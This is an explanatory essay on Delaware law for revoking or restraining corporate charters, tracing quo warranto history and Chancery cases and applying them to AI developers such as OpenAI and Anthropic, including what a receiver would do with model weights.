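# The Delaware Attorney General's power to restrain a corporation or revoke its charter

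## Why a state can end a corporation, and who acts for Delaware

The Attorney General of Delaware can ask a court to revoke the charter of a corporation the state has created. Revocation ends the corporation as a legal person. Lawyers sometimes call it the "corporate death penalty". Courts reserve it for severe and continual lawbreaking, according to H2O's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024), a chapter of an open-access law casebook. The Attorney General can also seek milder orders that stop a corporation from doing something without ending it, and has a separate responsibility for charities.

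These powers matter outside Delaware because many large companies incorporate there, including 67.7% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, according to the State of Delaware's *Facts and Myths* page. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, are also Delaware entities, though both are based in San Francisco.

### The charter as a grant from the state

A corporation is a legal person distinct from the people who own or run it. It can hold property and go to court in its own name, and it continues to exist after its founders leave. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, anyone can create one, wherever they live, by filing a certificate of incorporation with the Division of Corporations in Delaware's Department of State. This certificate is the corporation's charter and gives its name, its registered office in Delaware, its purposes and, if it will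 issue stock, the number of shares. Later amendments and merger agreements that change the certificate count as part of it.

A charter may state the corporation's purpose as "any lawful act or activity", which covers all lawful business unless the charter expressly limits it. Most business corporations use this formula, so breaking the law is almost the only way they can stray outside their purposes. A charter that commits the corporation to a particular charitable or public purpose gives the state more to enforce.

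Private contract cannot easily explain limited liability, the rule that stockholders do not normally answer for the corporation's debts, because the rule binds people who never agreed to it, such as a stranger injured by the company's product. Some scholars of law and economics still treat a corporation as a set of private contracts and the state's part in it as little more than registration. Filing is indeed routine, and no official has to decide whether the proposed business is worth having. But the state's grant of corporate existence is conditional from the start. Under the Delaware Code a corporation exists from the day of filing, "subject to dissolution or other termination of its existence". Its existence is perpetual unless the charter sets an end date, but "perpetual" here means only that no end date is set.

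For most of the nineteenth century, Delaware's legislature created corporations one at a time, by special act. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the US Supreme Court held that an act of incorporation was a contract, so a state that rewrote one unilaterally might violate the federal Constitution. A court could still find that a corporation had forfeited its charter by misusing it. In *Terrett v. Taylor* (1815), Justice Joseph Story had described forfeiture for misuse as a tacit condition of every corporate grant.

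Delaware also protected its power to revoke charters. Delaware Lawyer (2021), a magazine for the state's legal profession, recounts that an 1875 amendment allowed a general incorporation law for limited types of company, provided that the legislature kept that power. The general laws that followed were cumbersome, and businesses kept asking for special acts. For a fee, lobbyists pushed what critics called "wild-cat schemes" through the legislature.

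Delaware's 1897 constitution ended most of this trade. Article IX requires the legislature to create corporations only under general law, with exceptions for municipal corporations, banks and certain institutions that the state supports. The same article requires the legislature to provide for revoking the charters of "all corporations" for abuse, misuse or nonuse of their powers, and it assigns all such proceedings to the Attorney General. Because the constitution requires this power of revocation, the legislature could not drop it by repealing an ordinary statute. An older corporation could not amend or renew its charter without first accepting the new constitution.

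Delaware's grounds are narrower than those in a similar clause Kentucky had adopted six years earlier. Section 205 of the Kentucky Constitution, *Forfeiture of corporate charters in case of abuse or detrimental use*, also covers corporations that become "detrimental to the interest and welfare of the Commonwealth or its citizens". Delaware's clause has no such ground, and a Delaware corporation does not abuse its charter merely by doing a great deal of harm.

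Section 284 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* carries out the constitutional command by giving the Court of Chancery jurisdiction over revocation suits. Section 394 makes that entire law, including later amendments, part of every corporation's charter. Founders who file a certificate therefore accept that the state may revoke it, along with accepting the privileges it grants.

### From royal writ to state lawsuit

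The procedure behind section 284, *quo warranto* (Latin for "by what warrant"), is much older than the business corporation. Medieval English kings used the writ of that name to make a lord or a town prove its right to a franchise. A franchise was a privilege, such as holding a court or collecting a market toll, that belonged to the crown unless the crown had granted it away. A holder who could not prove good title could lose the franchise to the king.

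*A Treatise on Extraordinary Legal Remedies*, by the American lawyer James L. High, traces the history of the writ of quo warranto. The writ already existed when Edward I regulated it in the Statute of Gloucester of 1278 and again in 1290. It fell out of use when the crown abolished the justices in eyre, the royal judges who toured the counties. An "information", a written accusation that the king's own law officers filed in court, replaced it.

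Being a corporation was itself a franchise, so the crown could use the information against corporations. Davis (1917), in *Corporations in the American Colonies*, wrote that the corporation already had "a definite status in the social constitution of England" by the time of the first English settlements in America. Many of these corporations were towns, and Charles II and James II used quo warranto to bring town governments under royal control. The best-known target was the City of London, which the crown accused of usurping franchises and unlawfully levying money on its citizens and on strangers who came to its markets. *The Case of the Charter of London Stated*, a pamphlet printed in 1683, discussed the legal questions, including whether a corporation could be forfeited at all and whether the city's Common Council had done anything to forfeit this one. The king won judgment that year. Parliament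 reversed it in 1690, after the revolution that removed James II.

On May 28, 1687, the Privy Council of England also ordered the Attorney General and the Solicitor General to press ahead with quo warranto proceedings against the proprietary governments and corporations in America. The later Stuart kings used charter revocation largely against political opponents, and people who worry that an official might do the same today can cite these cases.

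A statute of Queen Anne's reign let private citizens use quo warranto to challenge a person's title to municipal office. Most American cases also involved disputes over public office, because American officials were elected and served short terms. But the states had replaced the crown as the grantor of charters, and they also used quo warranto against business corporations.

In *The State vs. The Real Estate Bank*, an Arkansas case of the 1840s, the state sued for the stated purpose of "seizing into the hands of the State" the bank's franchises. It alleged that the bank had wholly stopped using its franchises and had abandoned its charter. The court found this insufficient because the state had to show what the supposed surrender consisted of. But the court accepted that the bank had given good cause for forfeiture by assigning all its property to trustees for the benefit of its creditors.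 The Stuart kings had wanted compliant town governments, whereas Arkansas had to plead and prove that the bank had misused its grant in a specific way. Delaware's modern suit keeps that requirement, but the Attorney General now files an ordinary civil complaint instead of using the old forms.

### The Attorney General and the Court of Chancery

Under the state constitution, Delaware's voters elect the Attorney General for a four-year term (FindLaw, *Constitution of the State of Delaware, Art. III, § 21*). The governor commissions the winner but does not choose the officeholder, so the decision to sue a corporation belongs to an official with a separate mandate. Kathy Jennings has held the post since January 1, 2019 (Delaware Department of Justice, *About AG Jennings*). She won the Democratic primary in September 2026 (Bouthier, 2026, *Jennings easily wins Democratic primary for Attorney General*),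 and her party won every statewide office in November (Baker, 2026, *Democrats sweep statewide elected seats; Republicans search for answers*), which gives her another term. She will therefore remain responsible for what follows from OpenAI's restructuring, which she reviewed in 2024 and 2025.

The Attorney General runs Delaware's Department of Justice, which employs more than 450 people, according to the department's *About The Office*. Corporations are a small part of the department's work, which also includes prosecuting crimes, protecting consumers and representing almost every state agency. Under the Delaware Code's *State Department of Justice* chapter, a deputy called the State Solicitor is responsible for the state's civil cases, and the Attorney General can demand testimony and documents in an investigation before filing suit.

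The Attorney General, who is elected, can only ask for revocation. An unelected judge of the Court of Chancery decides whether to grant it. The court dates from 1792 and hears cases in equity, the branch of law that developed in England's High Court of Chancery to provide remedies other than money damages. It now mainly hears cases about companies, trusts and other relationships in which one person manages property or affairs for another, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Jurisdiction of the Court of Chancery*. A judge decides these cases without a jury, although the court can send disputed facts to the Superior Court for a jury trial. The chief judge is the chancellor, currently Kathaleen St. Jude McCormick, and the others are vice-chancellors. The governor appoints vice-chancellors for twelve years with the Senate's approval, according to the Delaware Public Archives.

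### Acting for the state and acting for the public

The Attorney General deals with corporations in two distinct capacities, and a good deal of confusion about OpenAI comes from running them together.

In a revocation suit, the Attorney General represents the state as the grantor of the charter, alleges that the corporation has abused that grant, and seeks to take it back. The Attorney General can act in this capacity against any Delaware corporation, whether it makes cars, trains AI models or runs a food bank. Stockholders, competitors and injured customers may have other claims against the company, but under the constitution they cannot bring this proceeding independently.

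With charities, the Attorney General represents the people whom the charity should benefit. Stockholders in an ordinary company stand to lose money when directors misuse its assets, and they can sue. A charity has no such owners, and its beneficiaries may be a group as large and vague as "the poor of Wilmington" or, for OpenAI's nonprofit, humanity. The common law made the Attorney General responsible for protecting them. Delaware's legislature preserved this role when it reorganized the office, and the Delaware Code continues the common-law powers that the Attorney General held before January 1, 1969. The Attorney General usually tries to keep a charity's assets devoted to its purpose, and ending the charity may defeat that aim.

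The Attorney General's oversight of charities covers far fewer entities than the power to revoke charters, but it can begin earlier. The Attorney General can question a charity's plan to transfer valuable assets before anyone has abused a charter. This oversight gave the office its central role in OpenAI's restructuring, but gives it no comparable role at Anthropic, which is not a charity.

### Kinds of entity, and where the AI developers fit

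A stock corporation, the usual form for a business, issues shares, and its stockholders elect the board of directors. A nonstock corporation cannot issue shares and has members instead. Under the Delaware Code, a nonstock corporation whose members have no right to its profits or assets is a nonprofit nonstock corporation. If it is also exempt from federal tax under section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code, the provision for charities, it is a charitable nonstock corporation. A private golf club might well be a nonprofit without being a charity.

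A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit corporation with stockholders, though its name can make it sound like a charity. Its directors must balance profit, the interests of those the company affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. The state can revoke a PBC's charter as it can any other corporation's, but being a PBC does not bring the company under charity oversight.

A limited liability company, or LLC, is not a corporation, so section 284 does not apply to it. An LLC is created by a certificate of formation under a separate statute, and its owners arrange most of its internal affairs by agreement. A parallel provision, section 18-112 of the Delaware LLC Act, lets the Attorney General ask the Court of Chancery to cancel the certificate, according to H2O.

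OpenAI combines two of these forms. The OpenAI Foundation, whose legal name is OpenAI, Inc., is a Delaware charitable nonstock corporation. It controls OpenAI Group PBC, a Delaware public benefit corporation that runs the business. The Attorney General has authority over the Foundation both as a corporation and as a charity, but has direct authority over the operating company only as a corporation. Charity oversight of the Foundation still bears on how it uses its control of the company. Anthropic is a Delaware PBC that is not controlled by a charity.

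Alphabet, Amazon and Meta are ordinary stock corporations that listed Delaware as their state of incorporation in their annual reports for 2024. Alphabet's subsidiary Google is a Delaware LLC. Microsoft is a Washington corporation, and Elon Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023, so Delaware cannot revoke either company's charter.

| Power | What the Attorney General can do | Entities within reach |
|---|---|---|
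| Revocation | Ask the Court of Chancery to end a corporation's charter for abuse, misuse or nonuse | Every Delaware corporation: stock, nonstock or PBC. For LLCs, the LLC Act has a parallel provision |
| Injunction | Ask the court to forbid unauthorized business, meaning activity outside the purposes or powers in the charter | Every Delaware corporation |
| Investigation | Compel testimony and documents in matters of "public peace, safety and justice" | Any person or entity subject to a Delaware subpoena |
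| Charity oversight | Act for the public to keep a charity's assets devoted to its purpose | Charitable entities only, such as the OpenAI Foundation |

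## How a revocation suit runs, from complaint to winding up

The Attorney General sues under Section 284, which sets out the grounds for revocation, who may ask for it and which court decides. The section has three short subsections and covers in much less detail what happens afterward to the company's property, creditors and unfinished lawsuits. Those matters fall mostly under neighboring sections that apply to any dissolved Delaware corporation, including one that its owners chose to close.

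### From complaint to decree

The Delaware Code lists abuse, misuse and nonuse of corporate powers as the three grounds for revocation but does not define them. Nonuse occurs when a company obtains a charter and never starts work, or stops and does not resume. The Attorney General cannot sue for nonuse during the first two years after incorporation, so founders have time to raise money and begin. Abuse and misuse involve a company using its powers wrongly. The two-year bar does not cover them, so in principle the Attorney General could sue a company for abuse in its first month. Judges usually look for sustained fraud or lawbreaking before they find abuse.

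The suit starts with a civil complaint. In *Young v. National Ass'n for Advance. of White People*, Vice Chancellor Marvel (1954) noted that older versions of the statute called it a "bill in equity" and that the revisers of the code substituted the modern word. In that case the Attorney General, H. Albert Young, had sued a segregationist group that incorporated in Delaware in December 1953. The group asked the court to dismiss the complaint because Young had sued in his own name, whereas the state constitution requires prosecutions to run in the name of the State. Marvel ruled that a revocation suit is not a prosecution and let the complaint stand. Section 284 also does not require a criminal conviction before the Attorney General can sue.

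The company keeps its charter while the suit is pending. Young asked for a preliminary injunction that would have stopped the group from collecting dues, spending money or doing anything else in its corporate name. Marvel refused because such a broad order would have left the group as powerless as "a death sentence after final hearing" would, and granting it would have meant deciding in advance that the group had no real defense. An AI developer in the same position could probably keep training models and serving customers until final judgment, unless the Attorney General won a narrower order.

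Section 284 gives the court jurisdiction to revoke a charter but does not require it to, so the court can apparently decline even if the Attorney General proves abuse or another ground for revocation. The losing side can appeal to the Delaware Supreme Court.

If the court revokes the charter, section 285 requires the Register in Chancery, the court's clerk for the county, to file the decree with the Secretary of State "forthwith". The Secretary then notes the decree on the corporation's charter and in the index of charters, so that lenders and customers can find it in the public record.

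### Who may bring the suit

Until 2018, the statute gave private people a formal role in these suits. Under the Delaware Code's *Revocation or forfeiture of charter; proceedings* (2016), the Attorney General was to proceed either on the office's own motion or "upon the relation of a proper party". A relator is the private person at whose request, and in whose interest, the Attorney General sues. In early revocation suits against the Decimo Club and the Eastern Bankers Corporation, the Attorney General was the named complainant and private parties were the relators.

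However, a relator could not sue in the Attorney General's name without the Attorney General's involvement. In *Morford v. Trustees of Middletown Academy* (25 Del. Ch., 1940), the Attorney General had neither signed nor verified the relator's complaint, and the Court of Chancery agreed with the defendants that it was defective. As Marvel later quoted the ruling, the Attorney General alone "may properly be a complainant in a suit to forfeit a charter". *Morford* also traced the power to forfeit charters to the common law rather than the state constitution.

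The legislature rewrote section 284 in Senate Bill 180, which passed the Senate 20 to 0 and the House 41 to 0, exceeding the two-thirds of each house that the Delaware Constitution requires for a general incorporation law. The governor signed the bill on July 23, 2018, and the changes to section 284 took effect on August 1. Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2018) states in its synopsis that the amendment would "clarify that the Attorney General has the exclusive authority" to seek revocation. It also explains that electronic filing had made the old county requirement unnecessary.

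| Point | Section 284 in 2016 | Section 284 since August 1, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the suit | Attorney General's own motion, or "the relation of a proper party" | "Upon motion by the Attorney General" |
| Place of filing | The county of the corporation's registered office | The Court of Chancery, in any county |
| People the court may put in charge afterward | Receivers, "or otherwise" | Trustees, receivers, "or otherwise" |
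| Reach of the winding-up power | Revocations by any court, under any section of the corporation title "or otherwise" | Revocations by the Court of Chancery under section 284 |

The synopsis does not mention the last change in the table, which matters for the rarer kind of forfeiture under section 323. *Analysis of the 2018 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2018), by two lawyers at the Wilmington firm Morris Nichols, also omits it and treats the other changes as tidying up an "infrequently used process".

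The amendment mostly did "clarify" the law. Article IX of the constitution already assigned revocation proceedings to the Attorney General, and the court in *Morford* had enforced that rule against a relator 78 years earlier. But the old wording provided that the Attorney General "shall" proceed upon the relation of a proper party, which a determined relator could have read as a duty to sue on request. The amendment removed the phrase on which that reading depended. The current text still contains "shall", but there it governs how the Attorney General proceeds, namely by complaint in Chancery.

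The legislature could restore relators through an ordinary bill passed by the necessary majority, but letting citizens sue without the Attorney General would almost certainly require a constitutional amendment.

### What everyone else can do

A citizen, a rival company or a shareholder can still send evidence to the Attorney General and ask for a suit, but section 284 does not require the Attorney General to investigate or reply.

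Private litigants also cannot seek revocation indirectly. In *Mayor of Wilmington v. Addicks*, a corporation with a perpetual charter had gone through a renewal procedure as a precaution, and an opponent argued that it had thereby surrendered or forfeited the original grant. A party could not raise that question "collaterally", meaning in a suit about something else. It belonged in a quo warranto proceeding in the name of the State. By the same rule, a customer who owes an AI developer money cannot avoid paying by arguing that the developer has broken so many laws that it has forfeited its charter. Until a court revokes the charter, the developer remains a corporation and can collect what it is owed.

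Shareholders have other ways to close a company, but only if they hold enough of its stock. Under section 275, dissolution ordinarily requires a board resolution and the votes of a majority of the outstanding stock. Stockholders can act without the board only if all those entitled to vote consent in writing. If two stockholders each own half of a joint venture and disagree about ending it, section 273 lets either of them petition the Court of Chancery. A shareholder with a small stake who thinks the company is dangerous has none of these options, but may be able to sue the directors for breaching their duties. Even if that suit succeeds, the charter stays in place, as it does when a rival or an injured customer wins a suit against the company.

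If the Attorney General receives strong evidence and declines to act, the obvious step would be to seek a writ of mandamus, a court order to perform a legal duty. The petitioner could not start in the Delaware Supreme Court. In *Matter of Desmond*, that court cited its 2012 ruling that it has no jurisdiction to issue the writ to the Attorney General, and it dismissed another such petition in *In the Matter of the Petition of George K. Trammell, III* (2018).

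The Superior Court, Delaware's main trial court, can hear a mandamus petition, but mandamus is available only for a duty so precisely prescribed that "nothing is left to discretion or judgment". In *Evans v. Delaware Division of Substance Abuse & Mental Health* (2026), the court dismissed a petition seeking $25,000 from the state's opioid settlement to fund a lawsuit for prisoners, because the governing statute left the distribution of the money to a commission's judgment.

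The Attorney General rarely has a nondiscretionary duty to bring an enforcement action. Prison Legal News' *Delaware Attorney General Has No Duty to Initiate Enforcement Proceedings* summarizes *Proctor v. Brady* (2007), in which a prisoner tried to make the Attorney General enforce the state's Freedom of Information Act. The prisoner lost in the Superior Court and again on appeal because he had not shown that the Attorney General had refused to perform a nondiscretionary duty owed to him. *Proctor* concerned public records, so it does not settle the question for section 284, but its reasoning carries over easily. Deciding whether a company has abused its charter, and whether revocation would do more good than harm, takes judgment and is far from a ministerial task. A court is therefore very unlikely to reverse a refusal to sue, and people who object to one will have to make their case to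 the voters or the legislature.

### The suit the Attorney General must bring

Delaware law removes discretion in one situation. Under section 323 of the Delaware Code, *Failure of corporation to obey writ of mandamus* (2023), a corporation can lose its charter for disobeying a court order.

The sequence begins when a Delaware court issues a peremptory writ of mandamus against the corporation. This is a final command, and the corporation gets no further chance to explain why it should not comply. If the corporation has not obeyed 30 days after receiving the writ, any party with an interest in the mandamus case can file a statement of that fact with the Attorney General, who must then "forthwith commence proceedings of quo warranto". If the Attorney General proves the disobedience, the court "shall decree the charter of the corporation forfeited".

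Both commands differ from section 284, which lets the Attorney General choose whether to sue and gives the court a power without specifying when to use it. Under section 323, a private litigant also takes the first step, by making the statement that triggers the duty. An Attorney General who received a proper statement and did nothing would be in a weaker position than the one in *Proctor*, because the duty is specific and leaves little discretion. The litigant could plausibly ask the Superior Court for a second writ of mandamus, this time against the Attorney General.

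Section 323 is narrow, however. It covers only writs of mandamus. A company that defies an injunction from the Court of Chancery risks punishment for contempt, and its defiance might help to prove abuse under section 284, but section 323 does not apply. The writ must also come from a court "of this State", so an AI developer that disobeyed a federal court or a California court would not trigger the section. And the company has to disobey the writ for 30 days, knowing that the penalty is the loss of its charter, which few solvent businesses would have reason to do.

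Outside section 323, quo warranto in Delaware mainly tests whether people hold the corporate power or office they claim. In *State v. Hancock*, an 1899 Superior Court case, Lore dealt with a group that called itself the Delaware Electric Railway Company. The Attorney General alleged that the group had begun to lay a railway along the State Road near Dover without a charter. Section 284 would have been no use against such a group, because there would have been no charter to revoke. Under the old procedure, the court first ordered the group to show cause why the Attorney General should not file an information, and set out the proposed text in the order.

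Nobody in Delaware used an information of this kind until 1881, according to Judge Woolley's opinion for the Delaware Supreme Court in a 1911 appeal, although colonial statutes had given the colony's courts the powers of the English royal court that heard such cases. In that first case, *State Ex Rel. Dunlap v. Stewart*, the Attorney General proceeded in Delaware Superior Court at the relation of eight people against six others in a dispute involving Christ Church in Delaware City.

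Woolley's own case arose from a fight over a textile company. At a stockholders' meeting in May 1908, two camps each held 1,000 shares of common stock. The Brooks family also voted 1,000 preferred shares, which had no vote under the charter, and took over the board. The Attorney General, with the Superior Court's permission, filed an information accusing two of the Brookses of usurping their directorships. They replied that quo warranto was for public offices and that a textile company was a purely private business. Woolley agreed that nobody could use the remedy for "mere private grievances", but he reasoned that a directorship had a public character because the state had granted the charter, whatever the company's business.

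A quo warranto action can oust a director, but the company continues under someone else. Stockholders and directors can also now take a contested election directly to the Court of Chancery under section 225 of the General Corporation Law. A quo warranto action over who sits on an AI developer's board would do little for someone who hopes to stop its research.

### Winding up a revoked company

When the Court of Chancery revokes a charter under section 284, it can appoint trustees or receivers to take charge of the company and wind up its affairs. It can also make whatever orders are "just and equitable" about the company's assets and the rights of its stockholders and creditors. If the court does not appoint anyone at once, any creditor, stockholder or director, or anyone else who shows good cause, can ask for an appointment under section 279, even if they had no right to start the revocation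 suit.

The court may appoint outsiders as receivers or some of the company's directors as trustees. After a revocation for abuse, a judge would have reason to prefer outsiders. The receivers or trustees collect the company's property and the debts owed to it, bring and defend lawsuits, hire agents, and do anything else the corporation could have done to settle its unfinished business. They serve for as long as the court thinks necessary.

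The corporation continues to exist for a time after the decree. Section 278 continues every dissolved corporation for three years, or longer if the Court of Chancery so directs. During that time it can sue and defend suits, sell its property, pay its debts and distribute what remains, "but not for the purpose of continuing the business". A civil, criminal or administrative proceeding that began before the dissolution, or within the three years after it, goes on until the parties have carried out the final judgment, however long that takes. A corporation therefore cannot escape a pending case by dissolving.

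The Delaware Court of Chancery's decision in *Townsend v. Delaware Glue Co* (1918) shows how winding up works when the state, rather than the owners, ends a company. The governor had annulled a glue maker's charter for unpaid franchise tax, the annual charge that Delaware levies on its corporations. A trustee for the company's bondholders then sued the company and obtained a sale of its mortgaged property. The buyer tried to undo the sale, arguing that the company's directors should have been defendants. The chancellor disagreed and confirmed the sale. The company still existed for winding up, its officers and directors had a duty to do that work, and the court could replace them with a receiver at any time. *Townsend* involved a tax default and an earlier version of the statute, but section 278 still covers corporations that are "otherwise dissolved", which includes a company that loses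 its charter for abuse.

Creditors come before stockholders. Sections 280 and 281 offer an orderly way to find and pay them:

- The company, or the receivership that has taken over its assets, announces the dissolution and sets a deadline for claims at least 60 days away. It publishes the notice in local newspapers and mails it to known claimants. A company with $10 million or more in assets must also publish it in a national daily.
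- A creditor who received actual notice and misses the deadline loses the claim. A creditor whose claim the company rejects has 120 days to sue.
- People whose contracts might give them a claim later, such as a customer with a guarantee, receive an offer of security.
- The company asks the Court of Chancery how much to set aside for claims that nobody has made yet but that will probably emerge within five years. The court can extend that period to ten.

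If there isn't enough money to pay every creditor, creditors are paid in order of legal priority, and those of equal rank share in proportion to their claims. Stockholders receive whatever is left, but not until 150 days after the last notice rejecting a claim. If unpaid creditors pursue stockholders later, none owes more than they received in the distribution. A company that doesn't use this procedure must still adopt a plan that provides for existing claims and for unknown ones likely to emerge within ten years. If the court has appointed a receiver, the court's rules can change the notices and deadlines.

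A charity has no stockholders to take the remainder. The Middletown Academy, the defendant in *Morford*, was one such charity. The Delaware General Assembly's *Providing for Transfer of Property of Middletown Academy* (1947) gave everything the State had received, or might yet receive, from the dissolution of the academy's corporation to the St. Georges Hundred Historical Society, another charity.

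The loss of the charter is permanent. A Delaware corporation that forfeits its charter for a more ordinary reason, such as unpaid franchise tax, can usually revive it by filing a certificate of revival and paying what it owes. Section 312 bars any corporation that lost its charter under section 284 from doing this. Section 311 also allows some companies to restore their charters, but only those that dissolved voluntarily or reached an end date in their charters.

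The bar on revival refers only to section 284. Read literally, it does not stop a corporation that forfeited its charter under section 323, for disobeying a writ of mandamus, from seeking revival. Since 2018, the winding-up power in section 284 has not covered such a corporation either, but the court could still appoint a receiver under section 279, which covers corporations dissolved "in any manner whatever". The legislature may not have intended either result.

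### What would happen to an AI developer

If the Court of Chancery revoked a large AI developer's charter and appointed a receiver, the company's most valuable asset might be its model weights, the numbers a trained model uses to turn an input into an output. The weights are legally property, like a factory or a patent, and the receiver would have to keep them safe and sell them for a good price. The public would keep any copies the company had already released.

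The ban on continuing the business would rule out training the next model. Its effect on models already in service is less clear. Shutting them off immediately would break contracts with customers, add to the claims against the company and lower the value of everything the receiver had to sell. Section 278 provides for settling the business "gradually", and a judge could reasonably let the receiver keep the service running for some months while looking for a buyer. But a judge who had found that the service itself was the abuse would have good reason to refuse.

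Revocation does not cancel the company's contracts. A cloud provider that the company had promised billions of dollars for computing power would have a claim, and so would customers who had paid in advance. Both would be paid before the stockholders. Some contracts could pass to a buyer, depending on their terms and on whether the other party agreed. The court might also have to set aside money for people who did not yet know that the company's models had harmed them, which could tie up a large sum for years.

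A receiver cannot sell the company's staff. Employees would have claims for unpaid wages and could leave for any company that wanted them. Their departure could make the winding up more dangerous, because the receiver would need some of them to secure the model weights and watch for misuse of any model still in service.

Sections 278 and 284 restrict the dissolved corporation but not the buyer of its assets, so a competitor could then buy the weights, rent the same data centers, hire the same researchers and resume training. The old company's investors could also set up a new corporation to buy the assets. Neither section 284 nor the winding-up provisions disqualify the founders or directors of a revoked company from starting another. If the buyer were a Nevada company, Delaware's Attorney General could not sue to revoke its charter. The sale would still have to satisfy competition law and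 any other rules on such deals.

The Attorney General's best chance to prevent this would come during the winding up. Section 283 allows the Court of Chancery to issue injunctions "as justice and equity shall require" in these proceedings, and section 284 adds the power to make just and equitable orders about the company's assets. The Attorney General could ask the court to approve only a buyer that accepted certain safety commitments, or to keep the most dangerous models off the market. An order to destroy the weights would be harder to get, because creditors could object that the court was destroying property that should be used to pay them. That objection would be much weaker if the company had enough other assets to pay every creditor in full.

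Revocation also ends only the corporation whose charter the court revokes. A developer's subsidiaries would continue to exist, and the receiver would hold the parent's shares in them as assets to sell. To end any subsidiaries that are LLCs, the Attorney General would have to use the parallel provision of the LLC Act. For example, revoking the OpenAI Foundation's charter would leave OpenAI Group PBC in business and give a receiver the Foundation's controlling interest in it.

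## What conduct counts as abuse of a charter

Section 284 does not define abuse or misuse, and judges tend to use the two words together. Most of their meaning comes from three Court of Chancery opinions from between 1928 and 1958, and from cases in other states that those judges cited. All three Delaware defendants were nonprofit membership groups, so anyone applying the opinions to a large technology company has to reason by analogy.

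A fourth Delaware suit, *Satterthwaite v. Eastern Bankers Corp.* (1931), produced an opinion of about two pages in volume 17 of the Delaware Chancery Reports. When Marvel surveyed the law in the 1954 case about the segregationist group, he cited *Satterthwaite* only on who may bring a suit, not as an example of abuse.

### The two questions from the sugar trust case

Marvel started from *People v. North River Sugar Ref. Co.*, an 1890 case in which the New York Court of Appeals considered whether to dissolve a refining company that had joined 16 others in a combination known as the Sugar Trust. The company's stockholders had given all their shares to a central board of eleven men in exchange for certificates entitling them to part of the pooled profits. The board picked the company's directors and could remove any who acted independently. On the board's orders, the company had stopped refining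 sugar, which reduced the supply on the market.

The court called revocation "the extreme rigor of the law" and said that the state must give clear and abundant reason for it. It then asked whether the company had exceeded or abused its powers, and whether doing so had harmed or threatened the public. A merely formal or incidental breach was not enough. Neither was a breach that affected only private rights, because the people involved could settle that in an ordinary lawsuit.

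North River's best defense was that it had done nothing. It argued that its stockholders had sold their shares and that the new owners were running their property as they liked. The court accepted that a genuine sale would have made it hard to see what the company had done wrong. But the deed did not look like a sale, because the sellers had created the buyer and dictated the price, the buyer had never signed, and the terms set out what the supposed owners were to do with the property. The court concluded that the refining companies had formed a partnership, which New York law did not allow separate corporations to do, and it upheld the order dissolving North River.

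The court found public harm without deciding whether the trust was an illegal monopoly. It reasoned that the legislature grants charters for the public's benefit, so a company that gives up its independence to a combination defeats the purpose of the grant. This reasoning makes public harm easier for the state to prove, because a serious enough abuse is itself strong evidence of harm. After the judgment, the refiners reorganized under a holding company in New Jersey and continued in business.

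### A nonprofit that was really a business

The state won outright in one Delaware case, *Southerland v. Decimo Club* (1928). A promoter named Monjar organized the club in April 1926 as a nonprofit Delaware corporation. Its charter promised reading rooms, social life and the "general advancement" of its members, and it grew to more than 60,000 members in 37 chapters. At first Monjar kept each recruit's entire $20 initiation fee. He also owned a company that charged members $3 a month for discounts on merchandise and built up assets of about $495,000. The club's national convention removed his management in October 1927, and the new board made him hand over the company.

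The new board saw that combining fraternity with moneymaking worked well, and it looked for a lawful way to keep doing both. Anyone who joined the club now also had to join a New Jersey trust and pay it $5 a month. Of that, $2 supported the club's social activities and $3 bought shares in Decimo Industries, an ordinary business corporation whose dividends would pass through the trust to the members. With the planned membership of 100,000, this would have put $3.6 million a year into the business.

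The chancellor accepted that a nonprofit could run a business incidental to its main purpose without abusing its charter, though how far it could go depended on the facts. He doubted that the evidence about Monjar's time proved more than one man using a club to enrich himself. He thought the new scheme might have been legal if the profits had gone only to members in their separate role as investors in the trust. But the trust deed gave all the trust's property to the club when the trust ended, and that clause decided the case. It made the club the real owner of the business and the trust a "subterfuge". Profit for the members had become one of the club's most important purposes, perhaps the chief one.

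The club's lawyers argued that courts are reluctant to revoke a corporation's charter. The chancellor replied that courts do not hesitate when the abuse is clear, and he revoked the club's charter. The state did not need to prove a crime or show that any member had lost money. The club had taken the easier terms that the legislature gave nonprofits under the corporation and tax laws, while operating as another kind of company.

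*Decimo* does not make it an abuse for a nonprofit to own a large business. The Decimo Club sought profits for its members, whereas the OpenAI Foundation has no members entitled to its profits and can spend what it earns on its charitable purpose. The case would help an Attorney General more if a nonprofit used its stated purpose as a cover for enriching insiders.

### A club that kept breaking the liquor laws

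In *Craven v. Fifth Ward Republican Club* (1958), Chancellor Seitz granted a preliminary injunction barring a nonprofit club from selling alcohol on Sundays, on holidays and between midnight and 9 a.m., when such sales were illegal. The club was founded in Wilmington in 1936, and the purposes stated in its charter included charity for members, sound morals and the principles of the Republican Party. The Attorney General, Joseph Donald Craven, had sued to revoke the charter, alleging that the club was really an after-hours bar run for the profit of its president, Stephen Smith.

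Seitz reached this result on limited evidence. The state's Liquor Commission had found Smith guilty of illegal sales four times in seven years and had acquitted him once. Seitz wrote that four findings over that period, none of them recent, would not alone have justified even a preliminary injunction. But another charge was pending, and when Craven's side asked Smith about sales during the current year, he refused to answer because he might incriminate himself. There was also little evidence that the club did much of what its charter described. Seitz inferred from these facts together that the illegal sales had been fairly regular until at least the recent past.

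The club objected that the charges had been against Smith personally. Seitz called this "a distinction without a difference", because a corporation acts through its agents and Smith was one. The club also argued that the Attorney General should enforce criminal laws in the criminal courts. Seitz agreed that the Court of Chancery does not generally enforce them, but the legislature had given it the power to revoke charters. He said that continued serious crimes by a company's agents in the course of their duties "could very well constitute the misuse of a charter". Since the court could revoke a charter for such abuses, it could also restrain them while the case was pending.

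Seitz's wording, "could very well", is cautious, and he left the decision on whether to revoke the charter for later. It would need what he called an "overall evaluation", presumably including how serious the offenses were, how long they continued and how much of the organization's activity they made up. He noted that the control of liquor was "of real public concern".

Courts elsewhere had already gone further. In *Cosmopolitan Club v. Virginia* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state could annul a club's charter for misuse without breaching any contract the charter had created. The charter did not entitle the club to ignore liquor laws that Virginia passed afterward. In an Indiana case that Marvel cited, the French Lick Springs Hotel Company lost its charter for operating a gambling house. The hotel company is more like a modern company than the club is, since running a hotel is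 a lawful business.

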